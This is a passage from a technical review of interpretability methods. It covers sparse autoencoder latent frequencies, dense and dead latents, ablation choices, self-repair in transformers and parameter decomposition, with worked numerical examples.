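Firing frequencies range over many orders of magnitude, so researchers plot them as histograms on a logarithmic scale. In one of the SAEs that Bricken and colleagues trained in 2023, the histogram had two peaks, one near 1 in 10 million tokens and one near 1 in 100,000. Nearly all the latents they examined around the 1-in-100,000 peak were interpretable, compared with almost none around the other. In the SAE they studied most closely, 168 of 4,096 latents never fired and another 292 belonged to the cluster that fired very rarely.

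Bricken and colleagues thought that the rare cluster was an artefact of SAE training. More of these latents died when training ran longer, which suggests that many were already effectively dead. An outside replication that they published with the paper complicates this explanation. More than half of its latents fired on fewer than 1 token in 10,000, and almost all of these had learned nearly the same encoder direction. On one input, 95% of them fired together. The same direction appeared when training used different random seeds, so it may reflect something in the model, although the replicator could not interpret it. The individual latents in such a cluster are clearly not separate rare features.

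The number of dead latents also varies widely between models. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with identical settings on many networks. Almost no latents were dead for GPT-2, compared with 72% for AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. They traced the difference to the average activation vector, $\mu$. Before the SAE applies its nonlinearity, the input to latent $i$ is

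$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu),$$

where $w_i$ holds the latent's encoder weights and the offsets are still zero. The first term is the same for every input. For example, suppose one activation is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero by about 1. A latent with a weight of $-0.01$ on the large activation starts at about $-10$ and never fires. One with a weight of $+0.01$ starts at about $+10$ and fires on everything.

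Simon and colleagues measure this imbalance as $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert / \lVert\sigma\rVert$, where $\sigma$ holds the standard deviation of each activation. For an untrained ReLU SAE, they derive the expected share of dead latents as

$$\Pr(\text{dead}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad C = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $N$ is the number of samples. With $\gamma = 5$, the formula gives about 20% dead for 100,000 samples and 15% for 10 million. The larger sample finds some latents alive because it includes more extreme inputs.

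Subtracting the average activation before training eliminated most dead latents. At the start of training, the dead share fell from 98% to under 5% for AlphaFold3, and from 83% to almost zero for the protein model ESM3. Many dead latents therefore result from where the SAE's training starts, and are not evidence that the network has learned features it does not use.

Many latents are neither dead nor very common. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on models that find documents for a search query and counted the documents in which each latent appeared. Like word counts, these counts roughly followed Zipf's law, under which the $r$-th most common item appears about $1/r$ times as often as the most common one. A group of latents at the top appeared in a great many documents, and below them the counts fell less steeply with rank than word counts do. A smooth curve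 like this has no natural boundary between common and rare latents.

Tests of SAEs on artificial data may leave out many of the features that fire most rarely. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) gives its artificial features base firing probabilities between 0.0005 and 0.4. The lowest is 50 times the frequency at which Bricken and colleagues found the peak of their interpretable features, 1 in 100,000.

### Dense latents

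Dense latents, commonly defined as those active on more than 10% of tokens, are at the other extreme. They fit poorly with a method that aims for sparsity, and some researchers have added penalties to remove them. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE training creates them.

Researchers took an SAE trained on layer 25 of Google's Gemma 2 2B, removed all the directions spanned by its dense latents from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. As a control, they trained another SAE after removing the directions spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. The new SAE learned far fewer dense latents than either the original or the control. This held for dictionaries of both 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training did not get rid of dense latents, whose number settled within about the first 100,000 steps.

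This is good evidence that dense latents come from something in the model's activations. It does not show that later layers use it.

Dense latents also tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens had such a partner. An SAE latent cannot be negative, so the SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. The frequency of one latent can therefore understate how often the quantity is nonzero. If the quantity is positive on 40% of tokens and negative on the other 60%, one latent may fire on 40% of tokens and the other on 60%, although the quantity is nonzero on every token.

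Sun and colleagues identified six kinds of dense latent, mostly in SAEs with about 16,000 latents.

| Kind | What the latents track | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | Correlation with that distance |
| Context-binding | The current main idea, which differs from text to text | Steering shifts the continuation toward that idea |
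| Nullspace | Directions that the final conversion to logits almost ignores | Removing some of them changes how uncertain the model's prediction is |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens most promoted or suppressed share a first letter |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" | Word class predicts when the latent fires |
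| Principal-component | The direction in which activations vary most | Similarity between the two directions |

Position latents are plausibly always relevant, since predicting a full stop requires information about how far into the sentence the model is. Sentence and paragraph latents were most prominent before layer 10, context-binding latents in the middle layers, and alphabet latents at the end of the network. The number of dense latents rose in the last two layers.

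The meaning of a context-binding latent changes from text to text. One pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model toward one latent or the other, and a second language model judged which latent's earlier examples the continuation resembled. For the 11 best pairs, the judge found the answer unclear in 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53–80% when they came from other texts. The usual way to label a latent, pooling its examples from many documents, would hide this pattern.

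The clearest causal evidence on ordinary text comes from removing nullspace latents, which made up 40% of the dense latents at layer 25. Removing one of them changed the model's uncertainty far more than removing random latents did. The effect shrank when Sun and colleagues froze the scaling step that normalises the residual stream, which suggests that the model adjusts its confidence through that step. Removing other nullspace latents had a negligible effect on uncertainty.

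More than half of the dense latents remained unexplained. Some may be noisy mixtures of sparse features. Others may combine several real dense features, because an SAE can use many different sets of directions to reconstruct signals that are nearly always present. The classification also comes mainly from one model.

### Dead, hot and cold neurons

Frequency is easier to interpret for neurons because they are part of the network itself, but the sampling limit still applies. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) found that more than 70% of neurons in some layers of the 66-billion-parameter OPT model never fired on a large and varied collection of text. Larger OPT models had more of these silent neurons, and their other neurons fired less often. The silent neurons might be incapable of firing, or they might detect patterns too rare to appear in the collection. The second explanation is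 at least plausible, because in the layers with the most silent neurons, the other neurons also fired least often.

Inactivity on a single input is much weaker evidence that a network rarely uses a feature than inactivity across many inputs. In *Sharing Matters* (2024), fewer than 10% of the neurons that were inactive on one example of a factual task were inactive on all the task's examples.

Engineers measure the same frequencies to make models run faster. Song and colleagues profiled models on about a million tokens of Wikipedia, defined the "hot" neurons as the most active ones that together produce 80% of all activations, and called the rest "cold". Their system keeps hot neurons on the graphics processor and cold ones on the computer's ordinary processor.

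| Model | Hot neurons in one MLP block | Hot neurons in the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-30B (ReLU) | 26% | 17% |
| LLaMA2-70B (ReGLU) | 43% | 26% |
| LLaMA2-70B (SwiGLU) | 69% | 75% |

If every neuron fired equally often, the hot set would contain 80% of them. So activity is highly concentrated in OPT-30B but hardly at all in the SwiGLU version of LLaMA2-70B. Model size may also affect concentration. *ReLU² Wins* (2024) found clearly hot neurons in some layers of models with about 7 billion parameters but not in models with 1 billion, and offered no firm explanation.

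Whether the same neurons remain the most active, or "hot", depends on the timescale. Song and colleagues found more than 90% overlap between the most active 20% of neurons on different kinds of task, and concluded that the pattern is intrinsic to the model. *Make LLM Inference Affordable to Everyone* (2025) reports that about 52% of the neurons initially classed as hot in LLaMA2-70B varied in activity while the model was running. Keeping the division between hot and other neurons fixed made the system 1.63 times slower than an ideal one. These findings are compatible because a neuron can be active often on average over a task but inactive for long stretches of a particular text.

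Recent work treats a feature's firing frequency as dependent on the input. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes models with fewer than 30 non-zero neurons per layer on average, a number that varies with the layer, the token and the token's position. *SelectInfer* (2026) distinguishes neurons that are active for a particular task from neurons that are active for the model in general. The labels for frequency are not standard. *VLM in a flash* (2025) calls a neuron hot if it is active more than 99% of the time and cold if it is active less than 1% of the time, and does not name the range in between.

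### From frequency to importance

Frequent firing doesn't show that a feature matters. A large average activation can keep a latent switched on. If the latent's value barely changes from one input to the next, it gives later layers almost no information about the input, and replacing it with its average would change almost nothing. The nullspace latents with negligible effects may be another example, although Sun and colleagues measured only their effect on uncertainty. Still, small effects can add up over many tokens, as they did for the invented feature A.

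Rare firing also doesn't show that a feature is unimportant. Bricken and colleagues found a latent that responds to DNA sequences written as long strings of A, C, G and T. By the end of a long sequence, it was the only active latent, and removing it made the model worse at predicting the letters that followed. Song and colleagues' system likewise keeps cold neurons, which rarely fire. It computes the ones it predicts will be active on each input, and the model keeps its accuracy.

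How often a feature fires also doesn't indicate whether it has a clear meaning. Bouzid and colleagues had GPT-4o describe almost all of the 16,384 latents in their SAE for MAIRA-2, then use each description to predict when the latent would fire. They scored the predictions by $F_1$, which combines precision and recall and is about 0.5 for random guessing, and found no correlation between this score and how often the latent fired.

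One of the clearest latents, for an elevated hemidiaphragm (one half of the diaphragm sitting too high), scored 0.97 but fired on only 159 of 500,000 sampled tokens, or 0.03%. Another latent scored 0.40 and fired on 99.3% of the tokens. A high score does not show that MAIRA-2 relies on the hemidiaphragm latent when it writes a report. The 0.03% may also understate how often the model represents an elevated hemidiaphragm, because a second latent received the same description.

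Rarity is not a sign of importance, as the very rare latents in the 2023 experiments show. Frequency might still correlate with a latent's causal effect, stability or sensitivity, but each of these has to be measured separately.

### When the corpus changes

The Arabic latent shows how far a change of corpus can move a frequency. If a share $a$ of a corpus is in Arabic script, the latent's frequency is

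$$p = a\,s + (1-a)\,t,$$

where $s$ is its frequency on Arabic tokens and $t$ its frequency on all others. In the original training text, $a$ was 0.13%, and 81% of the latent's firings were on Arabic. Suppose it fires on half of all Arabic tokens, so that $s = 0.5$. Its overall frequency is then 0.08%, and $t$ is about 0.015%.

| Corpus | Arabic share | Frequency of the latent |
|---|---|---|
| No Arabic | 0% | 0.015% |
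| Original training text | 0.13% | 0.08% |
| Mixed-language forum | 25% | 12.5% |
| Arabic newspaper | 100% | 50% |

On the forum, the latent would pass the 10% threshold and count as dense, and in the newspaper it would be over 600 times as common as in the training text. A single frequency from a general web corpus can therefore hide a feature that the network relies on constantly for some users' texts. Reporting $s$ and $t$ separately for each language or subject avoids this. Readers can then also calculate the frequency for a different mix of texts, as long as the latent behaves the same way within each category.

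## What a feature contributes on ordinary inputs

Researchers have to intervene on a feature to measure its mean effect when active, which is the second factor in its average contribution. The result depends partly on the value they replace the feature with and partly on how the rest of the network responds.

### What to put in the feature's place

Zero ablation compares the normal run with one in which the feature is absent. This suits SAE latents, which are zero on most tokens. A neuron or attention head may never be near zero on real text, so zero ablation can push later layers outside their normal range, as Arora and colleagues note.

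Mean ablation compares the normal run with one in which the feature is held at its average, so that it carries no information about the input. A constant feature could therefore matter a great deal under zero ablation but not at all under mean ablation. The average can also be a value the feature never takes, such as 5 for a feature that is 0 on half of the inputs and 10 on the rest.

Resampling ablation replaces the feature's value with its value on another input, drawn at random. The replacement is always a value that the feature takes on some input, although it may not fit with the other activations. Experimenters compare the normal run with one in which the feature carries information about the wrong input. Results vary from draw to draw, so they average over several. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) used 15 alternative prompts and still found substantial variance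 between them.

An example shows how far the methods can disagree. Suppose a feature's value $v$ is 6, 5, 1 and 0 on four equally common inputs, so its average is 3. The output measure $m$ equals $v$ up to 4 and then stays flat, so $m = \min(v, 4)$. On the first input, $v$ is 6 and $m$ is 4.

| Method | Replacement value | Change in the measure on the first input |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | −4 |
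| Mean ablation | 3 | −1 |
| Resampling | 6, 5, 1 or 0 | 0, 0, −3 or −4 (average −1.75) |
| Attribution estimate of zero ablation | 0 | 0 |

All three ablation results are correct. The feature accounts for the whole measure when compared with its absence, but for only a quarter of it when compared with its usual level. On the fourth input, where the feature is inactive, zero ablation changes nothing, while mean ablation raises the measure by 3. Some of the largest effects of mean ablation can therefore come from inputs on which the feature was inactive.

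Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these methods on a common scale. They used pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ in a single detail. If a neuron has the value $v(x)$ on one statement and $v(x')$ on its partner, with midpoint $\bar v$, then replacing its value on $x$ with $c$ gives a "dose" of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(c - \bar v)}{v(x) - v(x')}.$$

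A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes its information about which statement is present, and −1 gives it the value for the opposite statement. Suppose the neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Setting the activation to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −1.5, which moves it past its normal value for the false statement. On the false statement, the dose is +1.5, so the ablation strengthens the signal the experimenter meant to remove.

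Mean ablation gives an average dose of about zero if the dataset has equal numbers of true and false statements. For single pairs, the dose reached a magnitude of 5.1 because the formula divides by the difference between the neuron's two values, which is sometimes tiny. Resampling from the same balanced set leaves the signal alone about half the time and reverses it the other half. Two studies that both report "ablating" a unit may therefore have done quite different things to it.

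### Estimating the effect from gradients

Attribution patching is much faster than ablating a million latents one by one, but the last row of the table shows how it can fail. The estimate is the change in the feature, $0 - 6$, times the gradient. The measure is flat when the feature is at 6, so the gradient and the estimate are both zero, although the true effect is −4. Taking the gradient where the feature is zero gives an estimate of −6, which is too large in magnitude.

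Integrated gradients, an older attribution method, averages the gradient over the path between the two values. In the example, the gradient is 1 along two thirds of the path and 0 along the rest, so the estimate is $-6 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = -4$, which is correct. The method needs several backward passes, and Arora and colleagues used ten. RelP, the better attribution method in their circuit study, needs only one. It treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a fixed number set by the current input, so a flat stretch in the response no longer makes the estimate zero.

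### Firing latents and causal latents

Attribution makes it possible to count how many of an SAE's latents affect the output, and to compare this with how many fire. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, did this for seven SAEs of different widths, all trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They ran 200 prompts from a general text collection and scored each latent by

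$$s_i = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\, f_i(x)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial f_i}\right|,$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the latent's activation and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the model's output distribution moves. They called a latent causal if its score passed a threshold, which they set at the 98th percentile of the scores in the smallest SAE and then kept fixed for the others.

| | Smallest SAE | Largest SAE | Growth |
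|---|---|---|---|
| All latents | 16,384 | 1,048,576 | 64 times |
| Latents firing on more than 1 token in 10,000 | 15,973 | 249,566 | 15.6 times |
| Causal latents | 328 | 1,427 | 4.35 times |

Sarkar and Deka conclude that wider SAEs keep finding directions that the model represents but find far fewer new ones that affect its output. The 95% interval for the growth of the causal count is 3.86 to 4.91, well below 15.6. They calculated that interval by resampling the latents but not the prompts, so it doesn't account for how the result might change with other texts. The sample is also small for rare latents. It holds about 100,000 tokens, at 512 or fewer per prompt, so a latent that fires on 1 token in 10,000 would be active about ten times.

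A fixed threshold can also produce this kind of gap by itself. Suppose the threshold is 3 and one latent has a score of 10. If a wider SAE splits that latent into five, each with a score of 2, the number of causal latents falls from one to zero, even though the five together contribute as much as the original did. Something similar may have happened here, because the number of causal latents fell from 328 to 171 as the SAEs grew before it began to rise. Sarkar and Deka give the same explanation for the fall, but they could not test it properly because they had not saved the latents' directions.

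The gap also depends on the threshold. Under the preregistered criterion, the causal count should grow less than tenfold at four or more of five thresholds, but it did so at only three. At a tenth of the original threshold, it grew 21.4 times, more than the number of firing latents, so the gap reversed. At three tenths, it grew 12.3 times. An appendix reports growth of only 4.0 to 4.7 times for thresholds down to a quarter of the original, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. The gap therefore applies to the strongest latents and may not hold for the many with small effects.

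The choice of SAEs also affects the causal count. The main comparison used a series in which about the same number of latents fire per token at every width, and the count reached 1,427. In the standard series, where that number varies, the count for the same layer of the same model rose from 328 to 28,801. Sarkar and Deka regard the second result as an artefact of the varying sparsity. Matching the sparsity does make the comparison fairer, but the gap between the two results shows that the count depends heavily on the dictionary.

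The top 2% of 16,384 scores is always about 328 latents, so the percentile explains why Gemma-2-2B and the larger Gemma-2-9B both have 328 causal latents, and why eight layers of the smaller model do too. Applying the larger model's threshold to the smaller model's scores gave 336, which is better evidence that the two models are similar. Sarkar and Deka also estimate from the growth curve that the number of causal latents would level off at about 1,990 in a sufficiently wide SAE. The estimate is based on four SAEs, and its 95% interval runs from 545 to 5,130 by one method and from 0 to 4,225 by another. Both upper limits exceed the layer's 2,304 dimensions.

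A more basic problem is how well the scores measure causal effect. On a random sample of 1,000 latents, the ranking by attribution score had a correlation of 0.84 with the ranking by exact activation patching, and above 0.95 among the top 5%. The correlation was only 0.36 with zero ablation and 0.19 with mean ablation, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The low correlation with zero ablation is odd, because activation times gradient is the usual estimate of the effect of setting a latent to zero. "Causal" here therefore means something close to "has a large effect under patching", and using zero ablation could have selected a rather different set of latents.

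Sarkar and Deka tested the method on 56 latents that earlier researchers had identified as taking part in subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70m, a small open model. On sentences that involve such agreement, 55 of the 56 were among the 5% of latents with the highest attribution scores. On general text, the method found only 4% of them, so a latent can be important for a task and still get a low score if the sample seldom involves that task. Sarkar and Deka also built an artificial dataset with 50 known causal directions and trained 24 SAEs on it. None of the latents that the method selected matched any of the 50, even loosely. They conclude that the score identifies latents whose firing pattern has consequences, not the directions that the network itself computes with.

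The comparison with frequency covered 20 SAEs of four designs. In three of the designs, latents that fired less often were more likely to be causal, with rank correlations between −0.70 and −0.10, though the weakest of these is close to no relation. The negative correlations are striking because the score averages over all inputs, so a latent that fires a hundredth as often as another needs an effect a hundred times as large, when active, to get the same score. In the fourth design, TopK, the correlation was +0.74. Sarkar and Deka attribute this exception to the TopK rule, which ties how often a latent fires to how strongly it fires. The results still count against using frequency as a substitute for causal effect.

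### Predicting the effect from the weights

A latent's effect can be partly predictable without running the model on any text. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use the fact that a latent adds its direction $d_i$ to the residual stream, and that fixed matrices in the model then read the stream. Multiplying the direction by the matrix that converts the stream into logits gives one score per token in the vocabulary:

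$$\ell_i = \mathrm{Norm}(d_i)\,W_U$$

A high score for a token means the latent raises that token's logit when it fires. For example, one latent in layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B scores highest on "your", "yours" and their equivalents in other languages. Liu and Deng multiply the same direction by the next layer's attention matrices to predict whether the latent changes what a token position attends to, or how much attention the position receives. A fourth calculation uses the latent's encoder weights to predict which input tokens activate it.

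Liu and Deng labelled a latent "semantic" if the ten tokens with the highest scores had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if the scores were concentrated on a few tokens. Averaged over layers, about a quarter of the latents in the two Gemma models and about a fifth in Llama-3.1-8B met these criteria. These shares depend on the chosen cutoffs, but the variation between layers is less sensitive to them. In Llama, few latents in the early layers point to a coherent set of output tokens, but more than half of those in the last layer do. The early latents more often have encoder weights that match a coherent set of input tokens.

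To test the predictions, Liu and Deng set latents to zero. In each of 16 layers, they paired each of up to 100 semantic latents with a non-semantic latent that fired on the same token and had a direction of nearly the same length. Removing a semantic latent changed the logit of its top predicted token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, while removing the paired non-semantic latent changed that logit by about 0.02 to 0.13.

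This comparison favours the semantic latents, since the token in question is one that their own weights pick out. A fairer measure is the KL divergence, which shows how far the whole output distribution moved and is zero when two distributions are the same. Its median was 0.016 to 0.38 for semantic latents and at most 0.005 for their partners. But Liu and Deng chose the token on which the semantic latent fires most strongly, while its partner only had to be active there. A latent adds its activation times its direction to the residual stream, so the semantic latents were probably adding much more.

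The attention predictions also held up. When the weights predicted that a latent would concentrate a position's attention on a few targets, removing that latent disturbed the attention pattern a median of at least 43 times as much as removing a comparison latent. For latents predicted to attract attention, the median ratio was 9 to 37.

So the weights seem to be a good guide to what a latent does when it fires at full strength. But they don't show how often it fires or how strongly, and every test used the prompt that activates the latent most. To estimate how much the network relies on a latent on ordinary inputs, we need to combine the prediction from the weights with measurements of the latent's frequency and typical activations.

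### When other components make up for the loss

All the ablation results so far rest on the assumption that a network relies only slightly on a feature if removing it changes the output only slightly. An early counterexample came from GPT-2 Small, in the circuit for indirect object identification, which completes sentences like "Anna and Paul went out, and Paul gave a book to" with "Anna". Attention heads called name movers copy the correct name to the output. Ahmad and colleagues recount that when these heads were removed, backup heads became active, and other heads that normally make the correct name less likely did so less strongly.

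McGrath and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as ones about which sport someone plays. They measured each layer's importance by its direct effect and its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top token, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when they ablate the layer by replacing its output and let all later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be larger because ablation also deprives later layers of information.

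In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more than before, which McGrath and colleagues call the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top token, also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore removed single attention heads, in several families of models, on text like that used in training. They define self-repair as

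$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens where they contributed most. The repair was seldom complete, so ablation still detected an effect. It also varied widely between tokens, and the correct token's logit sometimes rose after Rushing and Nanda removed a head that had been supporting it. Some heads had a substantial direct effect that bore no clear relation to the result of removing them. A researcher therefore cannot correct ablation results by a fixed percentage.

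Part of the repair needs no later component at all. Before computing logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. For a head in the last layer, Rushing and Nanda derive

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

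where $S'$ is the value after the ablation. Suppose the correct logit is 15, the head contributes 0.2, and removing it lowers $S$ enough that $S/S' = 1.02$. The first term is $+0.3$ and the second about $-0.2$, so the correct logit rises by about 0.1 even though the head was helping. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for 30% of self-repair.

The type of ablation matters here too. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, zero ablation shrank the residual stream in every case, mean ablation in 99% of cases and resampling in 91%. Zero ablation can therefore understate a head's importance more than the other two methods.

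### Backups and counterweights

When a later component contributes more after the main component is ablated, it may have switched on in response, or it may have been opposing the main component and now has less to oppose. The two cases look the same if the experimenter removes only the main component. Suppose the main component adds 5 to the output measure. In one network, a counterweight subtracts 60% of whatever the main component adds. In another, a backup adds nothing while the main component works and adds 3 when it does not. Removing the main component lowers the output measure by 2 in both networks.

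| Component removed | Measure with a counterweight | Measure with a backup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 |
| Main component | 0 | 3 |
| The other component | 5 | 5 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

In both networks, the main component has a direct effect of 5, but removing it lowers the measure by only 2, so self-repair is 3. In the network with the counterweight, the main component and the counterweight together contributed 2, so the ablation correctly measures their net contribution to the network. But in the network with the backup, the main component contributed the full 5, so the ablation understates its contribution.

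Ahmad and colleagues looked for the difference by changing the main signal gradually. In each of four models they found one or two neurons that carried 53–57% of the effect on whether the model judged a statement true or false. They weakened and then reversed the signal in those neurons, and measured what 81 later directions contributed at each dose $\lambda$. A backup should stay flat until the signal is nearly gone and then rise. Instead, 68 of the directions followed an approximately straight line,

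$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda,$$

and for 52 of them the slope $\gamma_r$ was negative, which makes them counterweights. One late neuron in Gemma-2-9B lowered the verdict score by 2.1 in the intact model and raised it by 3.9 once the main signal was strongly reversed. Lines that Ahmad and colleagues fitted to three doses also predicted the contributions at doses in between fairly well. When they turned to the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted a line, and all seven were counterweights.

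This is good evidence that much apparent repair is already under way in the intact model, but it does not rule out backup components that stay inactive until an ablation. Ahmad and colleagues selected directions whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", and a backup could easily fall outside that selection. They studied only one task, and they say that such a component would be a real exception to their account. In their study, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response, compared with the 30% that Rushing and Nanda suggest. But the two studies used different interventions, and reversing a signal may not shrink the residual stream the way deleting one does.

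### Whether a backup counts as used

By the earlier definition, the network uses a counterweight on ordinary inputs, because removing it from the intact network raises the measure from 2 to 5. The network does not use a silent backup, because removing one changes nothing.

The definition seems to classify the backup correctly, but it can misclassify the main component. If the backup restored all 5 units instead of 3, removing the main component would leave the output unchanged, so the main component would count as unused even though it had produced the answer. McGrath and colleagues raise this problem when they ask which component is responsible for the output. They suggest borrowing from theories of actual causation, which deal with cases where a second cause would have produced the same result without the first.

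A practical remedy is to hold the backup at its normal value while removing the main component. In the table's second network, this keeps the backup at zero, and the measure falls from 5 to 0. Freezing every later component would hide too much, because a feature often has its effect through later components. The alternative is to remove both and compare the result with removing each alone. It is hard to know which pairs to try, since 10,000 latents form about 50 million pairs. Ahmad and colleagues cite a 2026 method that removes the main components first and then looks for others whose removal now has a larger effect than before.

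Circuit studies often include a related test, called completeness. Arora and colleagues first checked that a set of neurons was enough to produce a behaviour, then set those neurons to their average values and left the others alone. With about 200 neurons in the set, this removed almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb. Strong backups among the other neurons should have preserved much of that preference, so for this simple task, at least, the circuit seems to contain whatever MLP backups there are.

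It is not clear why a network would have backups. Researchers once suspected dropout, a training method that switches off parts of the network at random, but McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model trained without it. They conjecture that training sometimes breaks components, which would make backups useful at that stage. If so, a backup could have helped during training but contribute nothing on ordinary inputs afterwards. It could also be active on some ordinary inputs where the main component is weak. Checking how often the backup fires in the intact model would help tell these cases apart.

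### Scoring parts of the weights

Parameter decomposition builds the problem of combined removals into its definition of importance. It divides up the network's weights, not its activations. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Each term, called a subcomponent, reads the activations along one direction, $V_c$, and writes along another, $U_c$. On a given input $x$, a subcomponent has a causal importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1. The experimenter keeps only a fraction of it,

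$$k_c = g_c(x) + \big(1 - g_c(x)\big)\,r_c,$$

where $r_c$ can be any number from 0 to 1. The importances are correct if the output stays approximately the same for every choice of all the $r_c$ at once. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays whole. With an importance of 0.4, at least 40% of it stays. If the importance is 0, the experimenter can remove any amount of it, in combination with any removal of the others that the formula allows.

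This is stricter than removing all the apparently unimportant parts together. If one subcomponent adds 3 to the output and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both count as important. In the network with the partial backup, the main component is important and the backup is not. With a perfect backup, the definition allows either one to have an importance of 1 and the other 0, so it does not determine which of them the network used.

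There are too many combinations to test them all, so Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey trained a small network to predict the importances and tested random removals. Training penalises high importances as well as changes in the output. An earlier method relied on gradient attributions and required researchers to choose in advance how many components each input should use. The new method recovered the known mechanisms in a set of toy networks, including two that the earlier method could hardly handle.

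In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They used both random and adversarial removals, with an optimiser searching for the adversarial combination that damages the output most. They divided the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 had any importance by the end of training. On average, 205 of these, or 2.1% of them, were important at a given token position. That figure depends partly on how heavily training penalises importance, so it should be read alongside the reduced model's performance.

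| Subcomponents kept | Prediction loss | Training compute at which the original model had the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had already reached after 12% of its training. The parts that the method scores as unimportant on each input therefore still contribute something together. The method fails more clearly on the adversarial test. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25, which means that the output no longer resembled the original. The importances do not satisfy the definition for every combination, although Bushnaq and colleagues do not think that complete resistance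 to such attacks is desirable.

The method also distinguishes activity from use within a single model. A subcomponent can respond strongly to the activations it reads but still have low importance, because later parts of the network suppress what it writes. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore record both the response and the importance of each subcomponent. Because of superposition, they expect that, in general, only some interactions will be important.

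## Whether the same features recur across examples and training runs

Researchers often trust a feature more if it recurs, either across examples or across training runs. Consistency across examples means that a network uses the same attention heads, neurons or latents on many examples of one task, such as addition problems. This is evidence about the network, although the result also depends on how researchers pick out the important units. Stability means that an SAE trained again from a different random start learns the same latents. Because the network and the text are the same in both runs, any difference between the two dictionaries comes from the SAE's training. Stability is therefore evidence about the method, and a conclusion about the network needs further argument.

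### One task, many examples

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured consistency in five open models with up to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of science exam questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every unit by attribution and called the top 10% that example's circuit. The units were whole attention heads and MLP blocks in one analysis and individual MLP neurons in another.

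Let $C_i$ be the circuit for example $i$, and let $S$ be the task circuit, the set of units that appear in at least half of the $n$ example circuits. Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to $S$:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

If the rankings on different examples were unrelated, each unit would appear in about 10% of the circuits, $S$ would be empty, and reuse would be zero.

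A unit can recur without mattering, so Li and Subramani also set the units in $S$ to zero and measured accuracy on new examples. Removing any large set of units does some damage. They therefore compared the result with removing a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and blocks:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(\text{random set removed}) - \text{acc}(S\text{ removed})}{\text{acc}(\text{intact})}$$

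If a model scores 80% intact, 70% without the random set and 30% without $S$, necessity is 0.5. Finally, a unit may matter to one task only because it matters to every task. To account for this, the specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy when its own circuit is removed, minus the average drop when other tasks' circuits are removed.

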